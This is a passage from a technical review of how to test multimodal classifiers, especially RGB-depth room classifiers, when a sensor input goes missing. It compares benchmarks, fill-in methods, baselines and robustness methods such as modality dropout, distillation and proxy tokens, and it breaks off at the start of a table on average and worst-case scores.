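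The benchmark also applies the same missingness to the training, validation and test data, so it does not measure an unforeseen sensor failure. A smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to that case. The researchers trained three of the models on one ECG dataset, fitted a new final layer on clean data from another, and removed half the channels only at test time. AUROC fell by 0.033, 0.013 and 0.071. In the main benchmark, where the models were trained on data with the same missingness, AUROC on that second dataset fell by 0.014, 0.006 and 0.046. All three models lost more when the channels were missing only at test time, but the smallest of the three differences is within the spread between seeds, and the two experiments differ in other ways.

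Lin and colleagues argue that using the same masks or rates in training and testing gives a model advance knowledge that it won't have in use. Their benchmark therefore uses complete training data, and each method has to handle every test condition with a single set of weights. Methods may still blank inputs during training, as modality dropout does. Mendes, Pereira and colleagues (2026) note in *Design Choices for Multimodal Transformer Learning with Missing and Longitudinal Healthcare Data* that modality dropout needs complete data. A depth map that dropout hides on one pass through the data is back on the next, but one that nobody recorded is never available. Two of the 27 methods, CPM-Net and GCNet, can't train without gaps, so Lin and colleagues exempted them from training on complete data. They then praise CPM-Net for its balance across modalities, but this isn't a fair comparison with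 the methods that did train on complete data.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Training data | Missing at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MuteBench* | Physiological signals and clinical records | Same missingness as the test | Whole channels, or gaps in time, at 20% or 50% |
| Lin and colleagues | Text, sound and video | Complete, but methods may blank inputs | Fixed combinations, and random removal at many rates |
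| Pham and colleagues | Text, sound and video | Same missing rates as the test | Random removal, at equal or unequal rates |

Changing the missing rate tends to reveal when a test matches training too closely. Maestro, a model in *MuteBench*, trains with a dropout rate that rises to 40%. On a dataset of wearable sensors, its AUROC fell from 0.956 to 0.931 with 20% of channels missing, about as much as some of the other models. With 50% missing, it fell to 0.864, the largest loss of the six. A model pretrained on complete data from elsewhere may also have seen complete pairs, even if the test is meant for models that haven't.

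### What replaces the missing input

The survey *Deep Multimodal Learning with Missing Modality* (2024) divides replacements for a missing input into simple ones, such as zeros, random values or data copied from a similar example, and ones that a generative model produces from the remaining inputs. Transformers can also mask the missing input instead of replacing it.

Zeros are the most common choice and the least well defined, so a paper that reports only "zero-filled" doesn't give enough detail for anyone to repeat the test. Networks usually receive standardised depth values, from which the code has subtracted the training average and divided by the standard deviation. Suppose the average is 2,500 millimetres and the standard deviation is 1,000. If the tester sets the raw depth to zero, the network receives −2.5 at every pixel, the same value it receives for a hole in a SUN RGB-D depth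 map. If the tester sets the standardised values to zero, the input represents a flat wall 2.5 metres away. Papers also differ in whether the zeros go in before or after the encoder. The buffer-replay paper feeds an all-zero sound signal through its audio encoder, whose output need not be zero, while Pham and colleagues replace the features themselves with zero vectors.

The training average is less extreme than zero, but it can look like a real measurement. A learned token, a list of numbers that the network learns during training, avoids this. *Missing-Token Prompted Reliability-Aware Fusion for Robust Polyglot Speaker Identification* (2026), which recognises speakers from face and voice, replaces an absent face with such a token to narrow the gap between the network's inputs with and without a face. The token must be used during training. If every training example is complete, the token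 is never updated and keeps its random starting values, so the test measures the effect of random numbers. *Knockout* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by randomly replacing inputs with placeholders during training, so that one network learns to predict both with and without each input.

Mendes and colleagues mask missing items in both training and testing. They point out that a transformer can mask only whole tokens, the units into which it divides its input. If one token represents an entire modality, the network must keep or mask a half-empty record as a whole. If the network cuts a depth map into patches, it can mask the patches with no readings and keep the rest.

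Once a model has been trained with missing inputs, the method of handling them may matter little. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, compared five methods with the same architecture on 307 patients, predicting who would develop Alzheimer's disease within 36 months. The methods were filling in the average, filling in several statistically plausible guesses, filling in the average and adding a flag that marks the input as missing, substituting a learned token, and removing the token. With inputs missing, AUROC ranged from 0.881 for the average to 0.897 for the average plus flag, compared with 0.907 to 0.916 on complete data. The differences between methods were within the confidence intervals, each about 0.05 wide, so the study could not have detected a small advantage. Singh and colleagues' detector scores also differed widely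 between methods before retraining and converged after it.

In a test without such retraining, the choice of fill can therefore make a new method look better by lowering the baseline's accuracy. Testers can check for this by scoring the baseline with two different fills. If its accuracy changes by many points, the result depends on the fill, and the tester should report both scores.

Generated inputs need a similar check on what information the generator received. *MuteBench* used a diffusion model to fill in missing ECG signals. This raised the mean AUROC by 0.001 to 0.038 when the signals had gaps, and lowered it by 0.006 to 0.028 when whole leads were missing. The diffusion model processed each lead separately, so it had no signal to use when a lead was absent. This result therefore does not show that generating a depth map from the colour picture would fail.

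### Which combinations to test

A model with $M$ inputs can receive any non-empty subset of them, which makes $2^M - 1$ input conditions. There are three for RGB and depth (both, RGB only and depth only), seven for three sensors, 15 for four and 63 for six. Each added condition requires only another test run if one trained model handles them all, but it also requires another training run if each condition needs its own model.

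Leaving out a condition is risky because some inputs can contribute much more than others. If Lin and colleagues had reported MMIN's results only for the condition where text was the one available input, it would have looked almost unaffected by missing inputs. An RGB-D paper that tests only missing depth does not show whether its model can classify a room from depth alone.

With more than a few modalities, testing every combination equally may give too much weight to combinations that rarely occur. Kamalov took patients with complete records and masked every subset of four costly modalities, 15 patterns in all: an MRI scan, a PET scan, a spinal-fluid test and a genotype. Another 456 patients in the same cohort had incomplete records, and three patterns accounted for 436 of them: no PET scan, no spinal-fluid test, or neither. An average over all 15 patterns would give most of its weight to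 combinations that hardly any patient had.

Pham and colleagues compared equal missing rates across modalities with unequal rates of the same average, for example 0.3 for every modality against 0.1 for sound, 0.2 for video and 0.6 for text. All six methods they tested on film reviews were less accurate with the unequal rates. Ada2I went from first, at 70.4%, to last, at 57.5%, while GCNet went from fifth to first. GCNet led the next method by only about one point, less than the spread between its own runs, but Ada2I's 13-point drop is hard to attribute to chance.

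It is less clear that the inequality caused the loss. Text is usually the most informative modality in this task, and the researchers gave it the highest missing rate, so the models also had less information. Giving sound the 0.6 rate instead, while keeping the same average, would help separate the two effects. For RGB and depth, the corresponding test would swap which input is missing more often.

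*MissBench* also reports an index of how evenly the modalities contribute. The paper describes 1 as perfect balance and 0 as dominance by one modality, but its printed formula gives the reverse. Anyone using the index should check which convention the code follows.

### Why the input is missing

Statisticians distinguish three mechanisms for missing data. *ICYM2I* (Choi, Jeanselme et al., 2025) illustrates them with a self-driving car that has a video camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

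- **Missing completely at random:** the lidar fails for reasons unrelated to anything else, such as a random fault.
- **Missing at random:** the failure depends only on things that the data record. Bad weather disables the lidar, and the video shows the weather. The name is misleading, since the failures are not random in the everyday sense.
- **Missing not at random:** the failure depends on something that the data don't record, such as a temperature that the video can't show.

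Sunlight through a window is probably the most common example of the second mechanism for an indoor depth camera, because it can drown out the infrared light the sensor uses and also shows up in the colour image.

The missingness mechanism matters because researchers often compare models on complete examples only. Choi and colleagues use a toy problem to show how this can mislead. The answer is 1 only if two input bits are both 1, and each bit alone gives an AUROC of about 0.83 on the full data. When the second bit and the answer went missing at a rate that depended on the first bit, the AUROC on the complete examples was 0.66 for the first bit and 0.93 for the second. A tester would conclude that the second bit was far more useful, although the two are equally useful by design.

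The correction weights each complete example by one divided by its probability of being complete. If only a fifth of sunny rooms have a usable depth map, each sunny room with one counts five times. In the toy problem, this brought the two values back to 0.83 and 0.85. In a dataset of 98,397 heart patients, of whom only 12,587 had a chest X-ray, it reduced the share of the total information that came from the X-ray alone from about 5% to 1.8%. The method needs every kind of case to have some chance of being complete, and it assumes that the recorded data explain the missingness. No test on the data can confirm that assumption, so it has to be justified by knowledge of how the sensors fail.

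Mendes and colleagues note that when a model trains on naturally incomplete records, the placeholder for a missing input can become a clue. A model might learn that patients without a scan are usually healthy, which can make it look robust on the hospital's own records, and then do badly when the scanner breaks and sick patients lack scans too. Removing scans at random from complete records, as Kamalov did, takes the clue away and shows what the model can do without it. It also allows a comparison with the prediction for the same patient when nothing is missing, which is impossible if the scan was never taken.

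Removing depth from every test image means the tester doesn't have to choose which images lose it, but the resulting average counts all rooms equally. In use, depth failures may be concentrated in sunny or mirrored rooms, where the colour image may also be harder to classify. A tester can count the pixels with no reading in each raw depth map to find the images where the sensor failed most, and score those images separately.

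### A specification for RGB and depth

For a sensor that may fail after deployment, the following test would serve:

1. Use the standard SUN RGB-D split, and hold out part of the training images for validation. NYU Depth V2 can serve as a second but overlapping dataset.
2. Keep both inputs in all training and validation images. Methods may blank inputs themselves during training, and the tester may blank them in validation to choose between versions of a model.
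3. Score one set of weights on all test images in three conditions: both inputs, RGB only and depth only. Report each score before calculating any average or minimum.
4. Let each method use its own treatment of a missing input. For methods that have none, set the raw values to zero before standardisation, then repeat the test with the training average.
5. Score the tenth of test images with the most unread depth pixels separately, using RGB only.
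6. If the test also includes partial gaps or random removal, fix each mask by seed and image number, give every method the same masks, and report the share of images that actually lost each input.

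## Choosing the baselines and methods to compare

A score for one input condition means little without scores from a few simple models tested under the same condition. When the depth map was missing, Clinger's LINet scored more than twice as high on SUN RGB-D if it had been trained with modality dropout, but it still scored lower than an ordinary RGB classifier. Reporting only the gain from modality dropout would be accurate but would mislead anyone choosing a model for a robot with an unreliable depth camera.

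### Baselines that every comparison needs

A comparison on RGB and depth needs two unimodal baselines, one trained on RGB alone and one on depth alone, because a user who loses one input can switch to the classifier trained on the other. If a robust multimodal model scores below that classifier, its only advantage is the convenience of a single set of weights. Each baseline needs the same network size, pretraining and tuning effort as the matching part of the multimodal model.

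A change in the baseline's score can reverse a conclusion. In *Modality Distillation with Multiple Stream Networks for Action Recognition*, Garcia, Morerio and Murino (2018) trained a model on colour and depth video of people performing 60 actions and tested it on colour alone. On camera angles absent from training, it scored 77.2%, against 71.4% for a network trained only on colour. In their next paper, *Learning with Privileged Information via Adversarial Discriminative Modality Distillation* (2018), they list 80.0% for that colour-only network on the same test, which turns the first method's gain of 5.8 points into a loss of 2.8. In their other test, on people absent from training, the baseline stayed at 66.5%, so the method's 73.4% is still a clear gain.

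The plain multimodal model, trained on complete pairs with no protection against a missing input, shows how much accuracy drops without one. Its accuracy with both inputs is the level a robust method should keep.

The third baseline is the same multimodal model trained with modality dropout as the only change. Many newer methods include dropout, so comparing them only with the plain model counts dropout's gain as part of theirs. *Robust Multimodal Learning via Cross-Modal Proxy Tokens* (Reza, Patil and colleagues, 2025) reports both comparisons. On film genre classification with every poster missing, its method beat the plain model by 32.1 points of F1 and the dropout model by 11.6, so nearly two thirds of the gain over the plain model came from dropout.

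A fourth baseline needs no extra training. It runs the multimodal model when both inputs are available and switches to the RGB or depth reference when one fails. Its dependence loss is zero by construction, and it matches the multimodal model on complete data. Based on Clinger's single-run results, switching would beat LINet with dropout by 2.3 points without depth and by 1.7 points without RGB. However, the system has to detect the failure and store one model per input condition, which takes a lot of storage with more than a few modalities.

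Garcia and colleagues' second paper has nearly the full set of baselines. The task is to classify the object in an image cropped from NYU Depth V2, with 19 classes, 2,186 training pairs and 2,401 test pairs. The networks are pretrained on ImageNet. Each score is a single accuracy without error bars.

| Model | Input at test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Depth network | Depth | 40.2 |
| RGB network | RGB | 52.9 |
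| Two RGB networks, scores averaged | RGB | 54.1 |
| RGB and depth networks, scores averaged | Both | 57.4 |
| The same pair, fine-tuned together | Both | 58.7 |
| The same pair, fine-tuned with modality dropout | Both | 58.9 |
| Dropout model, depth blanked | RGB and a blank image | 47.9 |
| Dropout model, depth network left out | RGB | 53.7 |

The baselines include the average of two RGB networks because methods that imitate depth often run two networks on the same colour image, and two networks together usually beat one. Such a method has to beat the average's 54.1% before any of its gain can be attributed to imitating depth.

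The last two rows come from the same weights. Leaving out the depth network scored almost six points higher than feeding it a blank image, and with the blank image the dropout model fell five points below the RGB network. Dropout made the model a little more robust, but the blank image still lowered its score, so whether it beat the RGB network depended on how the tester handled the missing input.

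### Modality dropout

For RGB and depth, modality dropout minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\,q_b\,\ell(f(x_r,x_d),y) + q_r\,\ell(f(x_r,\varnothing),y) + q_d\,\ell(f(\varnothing,x_d),y)\,\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the classification loss, $y$ is the true class and $\varnothing$ is the placeholder for a missing input. During training, the network sees both inputs with probability $q_b$, only RGB with probability $q_r$ and only depth with probability $q_d$, which sum to 1. At test time, the same placeholder replaces any missing input. The method adds the probabilities and the choice of placeholder as hyperparameters, but no computation at test time.

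Training on RGB alone leaves less time for learning to combine the inputs, so one would expect dropout to reduce accuracy somewhat on complete data. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study of Dropout-Induced Modality Bias on Robustness to Missing Video Frames*, found such a drop in Mandarin speech recognition from sound and lip movements. They trained five versions of a recogniser with between 0% and 70% of the video frames replaced by blank padding, and tested each with different shares of the video missing. Higher dropout rates reduced errors when most or all of the video was missing, but increased them when the video was complete.

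As the dropout rate rose, the recogniser's transcripts and internal features became more like those of an audio-only system. Dai and colleagues conclude that dropout had made it rely too heavily on sound and too little on lip movements. Even so, every version made more errors than the audio-only system when all the video was missing.

They dropped only the video, the weaker input in this task, which made a model that already relied more on sound rely on it even more. They also cite earlier work in which dropping the dominant input slightly improved results on complete data. This suggests that the effect on complete-data accuracy depends on which input is dropped in training, and results from models that drop several inputs are consistent with that. LINet's accuracy with both inputs was slightly higher with dropout on both room datasets, though in single runs.

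*PULSE* (2026), a dataset of people doing everyday activities while wearing sensors, includes a paired test of the same question. The researchers trained one four-input classifier with no dropout and one with a dropout rate of 0.3, over five folds (five different divisions of the training data), and scored both on 235 recordings. With dropout, F1 was 0.019 higher when all inputs were present (not statistically significant), 0.056 higher without the motion-capture data (p = 0.040), and 0.074 higher without the body-worn motion sensors (p = 0.093). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if dropout had no effect. With eight input conditions tested, a single p-value of 0.040 could easily occur by chance, so the evidence for any one condition is weak.

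Dropout also prepares a network mainly for the placeholder it saw in training. *Interference-Aware Frequency-Domain Fusion for Multi-Modal Saliency Detection* (2026) tests this with models that outline the most eye-catching object in an RGB-D image. Training simulated depth failure with zeros, and testing used both zeros and other failures. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are means over five seeds. A model that fused its inputs regardless of quality scored 0.855 with an all-zero depth map, 0.652 with an all-one map and 0.648 with a saturated image. Adding a learned router, a form of quality-weighted fusion that gives less weight to an unreliable stream, raised these scores to 0.893, 0.842 and 0.821. Removing the failed stream gave 0.895 in all three cases.

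The router gave the all-zero and all-one maps the same 15% share of the fusion, and the all-one map still lowered the score by 0.05, so a strange input can do damage even at a small weight. Real depth cameras may fail by repeating the last frame or returning a saturated one, so a tester who knows how the sensor fails should add that failure to the comparison.

### Learning depth features from colour

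A colour image contains some clues to depth, such as perspective and shadows. A method that predicts depth features from RGB can't recover the information lost with the depth input, but it can use depth maps during training to learn to extract more from the colour image than it would if trained on class labels alone. Any gain over the RGB reference must come from this better use of RGB.

The idea of a hallucination network, which receives RGB and imitates a depth network, goes back to work on object detection by Hoffman, Gupta and Darrell in 2016. Garcia and colleagues criticised that version for balancing more than ten loss terms in one training run, and split the training into four steps:

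1. Train an RGB network and a depth network separately.
2. Connect the two networks and train them together on both inputs. The depth network from this step becomes the teacher.
3. Freeze the teacher. Train a third network on RGB to match the teacher's features and predictions.
4. Fine-tune the RGB network and the hallucination network together, on RGB alone.

The loss in step 3, leaving out a per-layer weight, is

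$$L = (1-\alpha)\big[(1-\lambda)\,\ell(y,\hat{y}) + \lambda\,\ell(s,\hat{y})\big] + \alpha\,\lVert \sigma(A_d)-\sigma(A_h)\rVert^2$$

The first term compares the hallucination network's prediction $\hat{y}$ with the true class. The second compares it with $s$, the teacher's class probabilities, which a temperature $T$ softens so that they also reflect the similarities between classes that the teacher has learned. Training on another network's predictions is called distillation. The last term pulls the hallucination network's features $A_h$ towards the depth network's features $A_d$, after a function $\sigma$ maps both to the range from 0 to 1. The extra hyperparameters are $\alpha$, $\lambda$ and $T$.

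On the action videos with new people, the method reached 73.4% accuracy from colour alone, compared with 66.5% for the colour-only network and 79.7% for the model that received both inputs. This closed about half of the gap. These are single accuracies. The method also uses two connected networks while the colour-only baseline uses one, so part of the gain may be the usual benefit of a second network.

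Their second paper replaces the distance between features with adversarial training. A discriminator network receives a list of features and learns to predict the object's class if the features came from real depth, or "fake" if they came from RGB. The hallucination network learns to make the discriminator predict the correct class. This removes $\alpha$, $\lambda$ and $T$, but accuracy depended heavily on the number of features. On the action videos, the hallucination network alone reached 54.3% with 2,048 features and 72.1% with 128.

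On the object crops, this version scored 57.5% from RGB alone, compared with 55.9% for the distillation method, 54.1% for two RGB networks and 57.4% for separate RGB and depth networks with real depth. The lead over distillation is about 38 of the 2,401 test images. Training the discriminator only to tell real features from fake ones lowered accuracy to 50.8%, below a single RGB network. A standard network that estimates depth maps from photographs scored 50.2%, which Garcia and colleagues attribute to the fine detail missing from its maps. Object crops are small and their depth is noisy, so results on whole rooms might differ.

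Jaganathan and Vela avoid the need for an accurate depth map. Their module, GeomPrompt, computes a substitute for the fourth input channel from the RGB image and feeds it to an existing RGB-D segmentation model, whose weights stay frozen. GeomPrompt is trained on the segmentation task, so the substitute need not look like depth as long as it helps the model segment. A second module, GeomPrompt-Recovery, corrects a degraded depth map. Because the original model doesn't change, a system can skip both modules when the depth map is good and lose no accuracy.

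Their test replaces missing depth with zeros, so part of any improvement could come from removing a harmful filler. Comparing against an RGB-only segmentation model trained with equal care would separate this effect from any other benefit of the method.

Distillation can also reduce the drawbacks of modality dropout. Dai and colleagues first train a teacher on complete sound and video. A student with the same architecture starts from the teacher's weights and trains with video frames missing. An extra loss term keeps the student's internal features close to the teacher's, to stop the student drifting towards an audio-only system. For recordings with no video at all, they switch on small added modules, called adapters, that make the system rely more on sound.

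Segmentation has similar teacher-student methods. *Missing Modality Robustness in Semi Supervised Multi Modal Semantic Segmentation* (Maheshwari, 2024) uses a multimodal teacher to learn from both labelled and unlabelled images. On a measure of robustness to missing inputs, it reports up to five points more overlap than the best competing baseline. *Towards Robust Multi-Modal Semantic Segmentation with Teacher-Student Framework and Hybrid Prototype Distillation* (CVPR 2026) transfers both what the modalities share and what is specific to each. A fair test of any of these methods should include the student trained with dropout but without the teacher, to show how much of the gain comes from dropout.

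### Proxy tokens

In an image transformer, the class token is a list of numbers that summarizes the whole image for the classifier. Reza and colleagues add a proxy token to each encoder and train it to approximate the other modality's class token. In a room classifier that uses RGB and depth, the RGB encoder would produce its own class token and an estimate of the depth encoder's class token. If depth is present, the model adds the two real class tokens and classifies the sum. If depth is missing, the estimate replaces the depth class token.

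The pretrained encoders stay frozen except for small added matrices, called low-rank adapters. Training drops one modality at random in some iterations and minimises

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\big[\,\text{MSE}(p_r, c_d) + \text{MSE}(p_d, c_r)\,\big]$$

where $c_r$ and $c_d$ are the class tokens, $p_r$ is the RGB encoder's guess at $c_d$, $p_d$ is the depth encoder's guess at $c_r$, and MSE is the mean squared difference. Only training examples with both inputs contribute to the bracket. The extra hyperparameters are $\lambda$, the size of the adapters and the dropout settings. With all inputs present, the added cost is one token per encoder.

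Reza and colleagues ran their method with three seeds, with the same share of data missing in training and testing. In classifying film genres with 30% of the plot summaries available, it scored 52.6 (standard deviation 0.1), against 43.2 for the best earlier method. On Food-101 with all the text and 30% of the images, it led by 0.4 points.

The test closer to a sensor failure uses complete training data and removes one modality from every test example. Its results have no standard deviations, and the comparison is uneven. On videos of human actions with the sound missing, the proxy-token model scored 85.8% and the best rival 51.0%, but the rival has 22 million parameters (adjustable weights) and the proxy-token model has 172 million, mostly in encoders pretrained on much larger datasets. MMLoRA, which is about the same size as the proxy-token model, scored within 0.6 points of it on all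 three audio-video datasets when both inputs were present, but it does not appear in the missing-input comparison.

The internal comparisons are more informative. Setting $\lambda$ to zero, which keeps the proxy tokens but removes the training signal that aligns them, lowered accuracy on Food-101 from 75.7% to 73.1% without text and from 85.3% to 84.3% without images. But accuracy without text was 73.5% at $\lambda = 0.1$, 75.7% at 0.2 and 73.7% at 0.3. The two-point rise at 0.2 looks like run-to-run variation, and the headline comparison reports the scores at that value. Reza and colleagues describe Food-101 as having only a training set and a test set, so they probably chose $\lambda$ on test images.

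### Separate models that cooperate

*Lluna* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combines existing unimodal models and trains only the parts that connect them. Its standard pool has nine frozen models, three each for text, sound and images. Bai, Luo and colleagues first measured how ordinary ways of combining such models perform when inputs are missing. Averaged over seven methods, the gain from combining models shrank on all eight datasets as inputs were removed, and on six it became negative once only one modality remained. On those six, the combined systems did worse on average than the one remaining model whose input had not changed, which is dependence loss even though the encoders were not trained jointly.

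Lluna makes its prediction from two paths:

$$\hat{y} = g_{\text{priv}}([p_1;\dots;p_N]) + \tanh(s)\, g_{\text{com}}(z)$$

The private path $g_{\text{priv}}$ takes each model's adapted features $p_i$ directly as input, with zeros for missing models. In the common path, the available models exchange information, and each gives more weight to models whose predictions on the training data agreed with its own. This produces a joint summary $z$, from which $g_{\text{com}}$ computes a correction. A learned number $s$ scales the correction, so the system can rely on the individual models when combining them doesn't help.

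Training shows the system several input conditions for the same example. A consistency loss then pulls the summary computed from fewer inputs towards the one computed from more. For RGB and depth, with $\bar{z}$ standing for a summary scaled to length 1, this would be

$$L_{\text{cons}} = \omega_r\,(1-\bar{z}_{\text{both}}\cdot\bar{z}_{r}) + \omega_d\,(1-\bar{z}_{\text{both}}\cdot\bar{z}_{d})$$

where the weights $\omega_r$ and $\omega_d$ balance the two conditions. The gradient doesn't pass through $\bar{z}_{\text{both}}$, so the poorer summary moves towards the richer one and never the reverse. The full objective adds this term to the task loss and to a separate task loss on the common path. The extra hyperparameters include a weight for each added term, the number of rounds of information exchange, the relative width of the two paths and the number of conditions sampled per step. The preferred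 values differed between datasets, so a fair trial on rooms would need a new search.

The main measure is the average score over all incomplete input conditions, reported as a mean and standard deviation over five runs. Lluna came first on all eight datasets, none of which pairs colour with depth, with an average relative improvement of 4.26% over the best competitor. On WorldSense, a benchmark of questions about real-world scenes, accuracy rose from 31.2% to 33.9%, a gain of 2.7 points, or 8.7% in relative terms.

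Many of the competitors in that comparison had not trained with missing inputs. Bai and colleagues therefore trained ten systems, nine of them from that comparison, with missing inputs on three datasets, and Lluna's lead on WorldSense fell to 1.2 points. On ADNI, which concerns the onset of dementia, the Set Transformer (a network for combining an unordered set of inputs) rose from 73.3% to 82.1%, against 84.2% for Lluna. That 84.2% is two points above Lluna's mean over five runs on the dataset, which is 82.2% with a standard deviation of 1.3. If the mean is the fairer figure, the lead is 0.1 points. The ten systems have only one score each, and one of them, a simple network on joined features, scored 9.5 points lower after training with missing inputs. Either single scores on this dataset are noisy or the new training recipe needed more tuning.

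Bai and colleagues report that Lluna trains fewer parameters than the closest competing method, for example 1.3 million against 4.3 million on a humour dataset. This count excludes the nine frozen models, all of which must run when every input is present. For a robot that classifies rooms, running time probably matters more than the number of trainable parameters.

### Weighting training towards the worst input condition

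Modality dropout fixes the probabilities of the input conditions before training. *REMIND* (Wu, Shuai and Shen, 2026) adjusts the weights of the conditions during training, according to which has the highest loss. It is designed for hospital records with many modalities, where some combinations are rare. For example, if 30% of records lack depth and 5% lack RGB, independently of each other, only 3.5% have depth alone, and that group has little influence on ordinary training.

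Let $R_k(\theta)$ be the average loss of a model with weights $\theta$ on modality combination $k$. The objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda}\ \sum_k \lambda_k R_k(\theta), \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0,\quad \sum_k \lambda_k = 1$$

For a given model, the sum is largest when all the weight sits on the worst combination, so training minimises the loss of whichever combination is currently worst. In practice, Wu and colleagues move the weights gradually. Every few steps, they update

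$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \frac{\lambda_k\, e^{\gamma R_k}}{\sum_j \lambda_j\, e^{\gamma R_j}}$$

where $\gamma$ sets how sharply the weights react. As an invented example, take losses of 0.5 with both inputs, 0.8 with RGB only and 1.4 with depth only, equal starting weights and $\gamma = 1$. One update gives weights of 0.21, 0.28 and 0.51. If the losses stay the same, the next update gives 0.11, 0.21 and 0.68.

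If depth maps alone can't distinguish a library from an office, the depth-only loss will stay high however long the model trains, and the weights will keep moving towards depth at the expense of the other two conditions. That may be acceptable to someone who cares only about the worst condition, but a comparison has to show how much it reduces performance with both inputs present.

REMIND also gives each combination of inputs its own placeholder and its own way of routing features through a shared set of sub-networks. Wu and colleagues argue that combining a scan with a blood test is a different task from reading the blood test alone. The number of placeholders and routing schemes grows with the number of combinations. They report improvements over earlier methods on several clinical datasets, particularly for rare combinations.

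They explain the neglect of rare combinations by comparing gradients, and find that the gradients of rare combinations point away from the overall direction of training. This is partly arithmetic, because the overall direction is an average that the common combinations dominate. In a room dataset with complete pairs, no combination is rare, since every image can be used in all three input conditions. There the method only automates the choice of dropout probabilities, so the obvious baseline is modality dropout with a few fixed settings.

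### Editing a trained model

Across 27 settings, Sui and colleagues found that dependence usually outweighs lost information. They propose correcting this dependence after training with Geodesic Unlearning, which changes one layer of a trained multimodal model so that it processes its input more like a unimodal reference model. The reference must have the same architecture because the method compares the two models layer by layer.

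The method ranks candidate layers on a development set by adding two standardised measures from the earlier diagnosis: the angle between the two models' principal subspaces, and the gap between misclassified and correctly classified examples. It then splits the weight matrix $W$ of the top-ranked layer into its $k$ strongest components and a remainder $E$, and replaces the input directions $V_k$:

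$$W = U_k\Sigma_k V_k^{\top} + E \quad\longrightarrow\quad W' = U_k\Sigma_k V(\eta)^{\top} + E$$

The edit leaves the output directions $U_k$, the strengths $\Sigma_k$ and the remainder unchanged. The edit strength $\eta$ runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which adopts the reference's input directions. Intermediate values move the directions along the shortest path, so $\eta = 0.5$ reduces a 16-degree angle between the two models' input directions to 8 degrees. The extra hyperparameters are $k$, $\eta$ and the choice of layer. When all inputs are present, the edit adds no computation, and Sui and colleagues report that it largely preserves accuracy.

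In the SNLI-VE cross-attention model, the edit recovered about half of the dependence loss, but the result is still about seven points below the text-only reference. Anyone who can apply the edit already has that reference and could use it whenever the image is missing. The edit is more attractive on a device with no room for a second model.

In a classifier that takes RGB and depth, moving a layer towards an RGB reference should help when depth is missing, but there is no reason for it to help when RGB is missing, and it may hurt. A tester would therefore need a separate edit towards each reference and would have to report both, along with each edited model's accuracy on complete inputs.

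### The methods side by side

Few of the comparisons above settle whether any of these methods beats modality dropout tuned with the same budget. The table lists what each method needs and where a comparison is most likely to go wrong.

| Method | What it needs in training | Extra hyperparameters | Failure to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching to a unimodal reference | One model per input condition | None beyond each model's own | An undetected sensor failure |
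| Modality dropout | Complete pairs | Drop probabilities, placeholder | Lower accuracy on complete data; failures that don't resemble the placeholder |
| Hallucination network | Complete pairs and a trained depth network | $\alpha$, $\lambda$ and $T$, or feature size in the adversarial version | A gain that two ordinary RGB networks would match |
| Distillation with dropout | A teacher trained on complete pairs | Weight of the matching loss, dropout rate | Credit for gains that come from dropout |
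| GeomPrompt | A frozen RGB-D segmentation model | Settings of the added module | A gain only over a harmful zero fill |
| Proxy tokens | Some complete pairs, pretrained transformer encoders | $\lambda$, adapter size, dropout settings | Rivals with much smaller encoders |
| Lluna | A pool of pretrained unimodal models | Loss weights, path widths, rounds of exchange, conditions per step | Running cost of the pool; rivals trained without missing inputs |
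| REMIND | Examples of each modality combination | $\gamma$, update interval, routing design | Weight piling up on a condition that lacks the information |
| Geodesic Unlearning | A trained multimodal model and a matched unimodal reference | $k$, $\eta$, layer | An edited model that is still worse than its reference |

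## Computing average and worst-case accuracy over input conditions

A room classifier tested with both inputs, with RGB only, and with depth only has three accuracy scores. To rank several classifiers, researchers usually reduce these to the average, the lowest (worst-case) score, or both. One classifier can have a higher average than another but a lower worst-case score. The ranking can also depend on choices such as whether the average includes the condition with both inputs.

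### Definitions and early results

McKinzie, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *On Robustness in Multimodal Learning*, defined both summaries formally. Let $M_T$ be the set of inputs a model had in training, $M_E$ a set it receives in testing, and $p(M_E; M_T)$ its score. Then

$$P(M_T) = \operatorname*{avg}_{M_E} \; p(M_E; M_T), \qquad R(M_T) = \min_{M_E} \; p(M_E; M_T)$$

They call $P$ "performance" and $R$ "robustness". $M_E$ can be any combination of inputs, including inputs that the model never had in training. For a sensor failure, the relevant version is "missing at test", which allows only strict subsets of $M_T$ and so leaves out the condition in which every training input is present.

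Their main models start from contrastive pretraining, which teaches separate encoders to give matching inputs similar features, and then train further on a labelled task. In the missing-at-test case, these models averaged 31.2 on AudioSet (recognising sounds from audio, video and the video's title), with a worst score of 23.6. On Kinetics-400 (recognising actions from video and sound), they averaged 29.1, with a worst score of 11.1. Neither result has an error bar.

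Kinetics-400 has only two inputs, so only one training set (both) and two test conditions (either one alone) fit the definition, and the worst-case score is a single minimum. The mean of 29.1 and minimum of 11.1 imply scores of 11.1 and 47.1, and the lower one is probably for sound alone. On AudioSet, four training sets have strict subsets, so the worst-case score of 23.6 is an average of four minimums. Possibly no model scored 23.6 in any condition, and at least one probably scored lower.

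The paper's main result is that two changes to training improve robustness by 1.5 to 4 times, but that figure covers every combination of training and test inputs. One of the changes, self-distillation, teaches the model to make the same predictions from inputs absent in labelled training as from those present. On Kinetics-400 it raised $R$ over all combinations from 6.1 to 19.9, but the scores for inputs missing only at test time stayed at 29.1 and 11.1. This is expected because a model trained on both inputs has no absent input to learn about. Self-distillation would therefore not help such a model if, for example, a depth camera broke after training.

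The conference version, *Robustness in Multimodal Learning under Train-Test Modality Mismatch* (2023), uses the same framework. Newer work, such as *Generalizing Large Language Model Usability Across Resource-Constrained* (2025), sorts the cases similarly, separating dropped inputs, added inputs, and entirely new ones. However, *Sparse-by-Design Cross-Modality Prediction* (2026) uses "worst" differently, to mean the lowest score over seeds on unaltered test data.

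### Which conditions the average counts

Many papers include the complete condition in the average. Wei, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Multimodal Learning via Representation Decoupling*, compared methods for recognising actions on Kinetics-Sounds, a dataset of video clips with sound. Two of the existing methods in that comparison are ShaSpec and MMANet:

| Method | Sound only | Video only | Both | Mean of three | Mean without "both" | Lowest |
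|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
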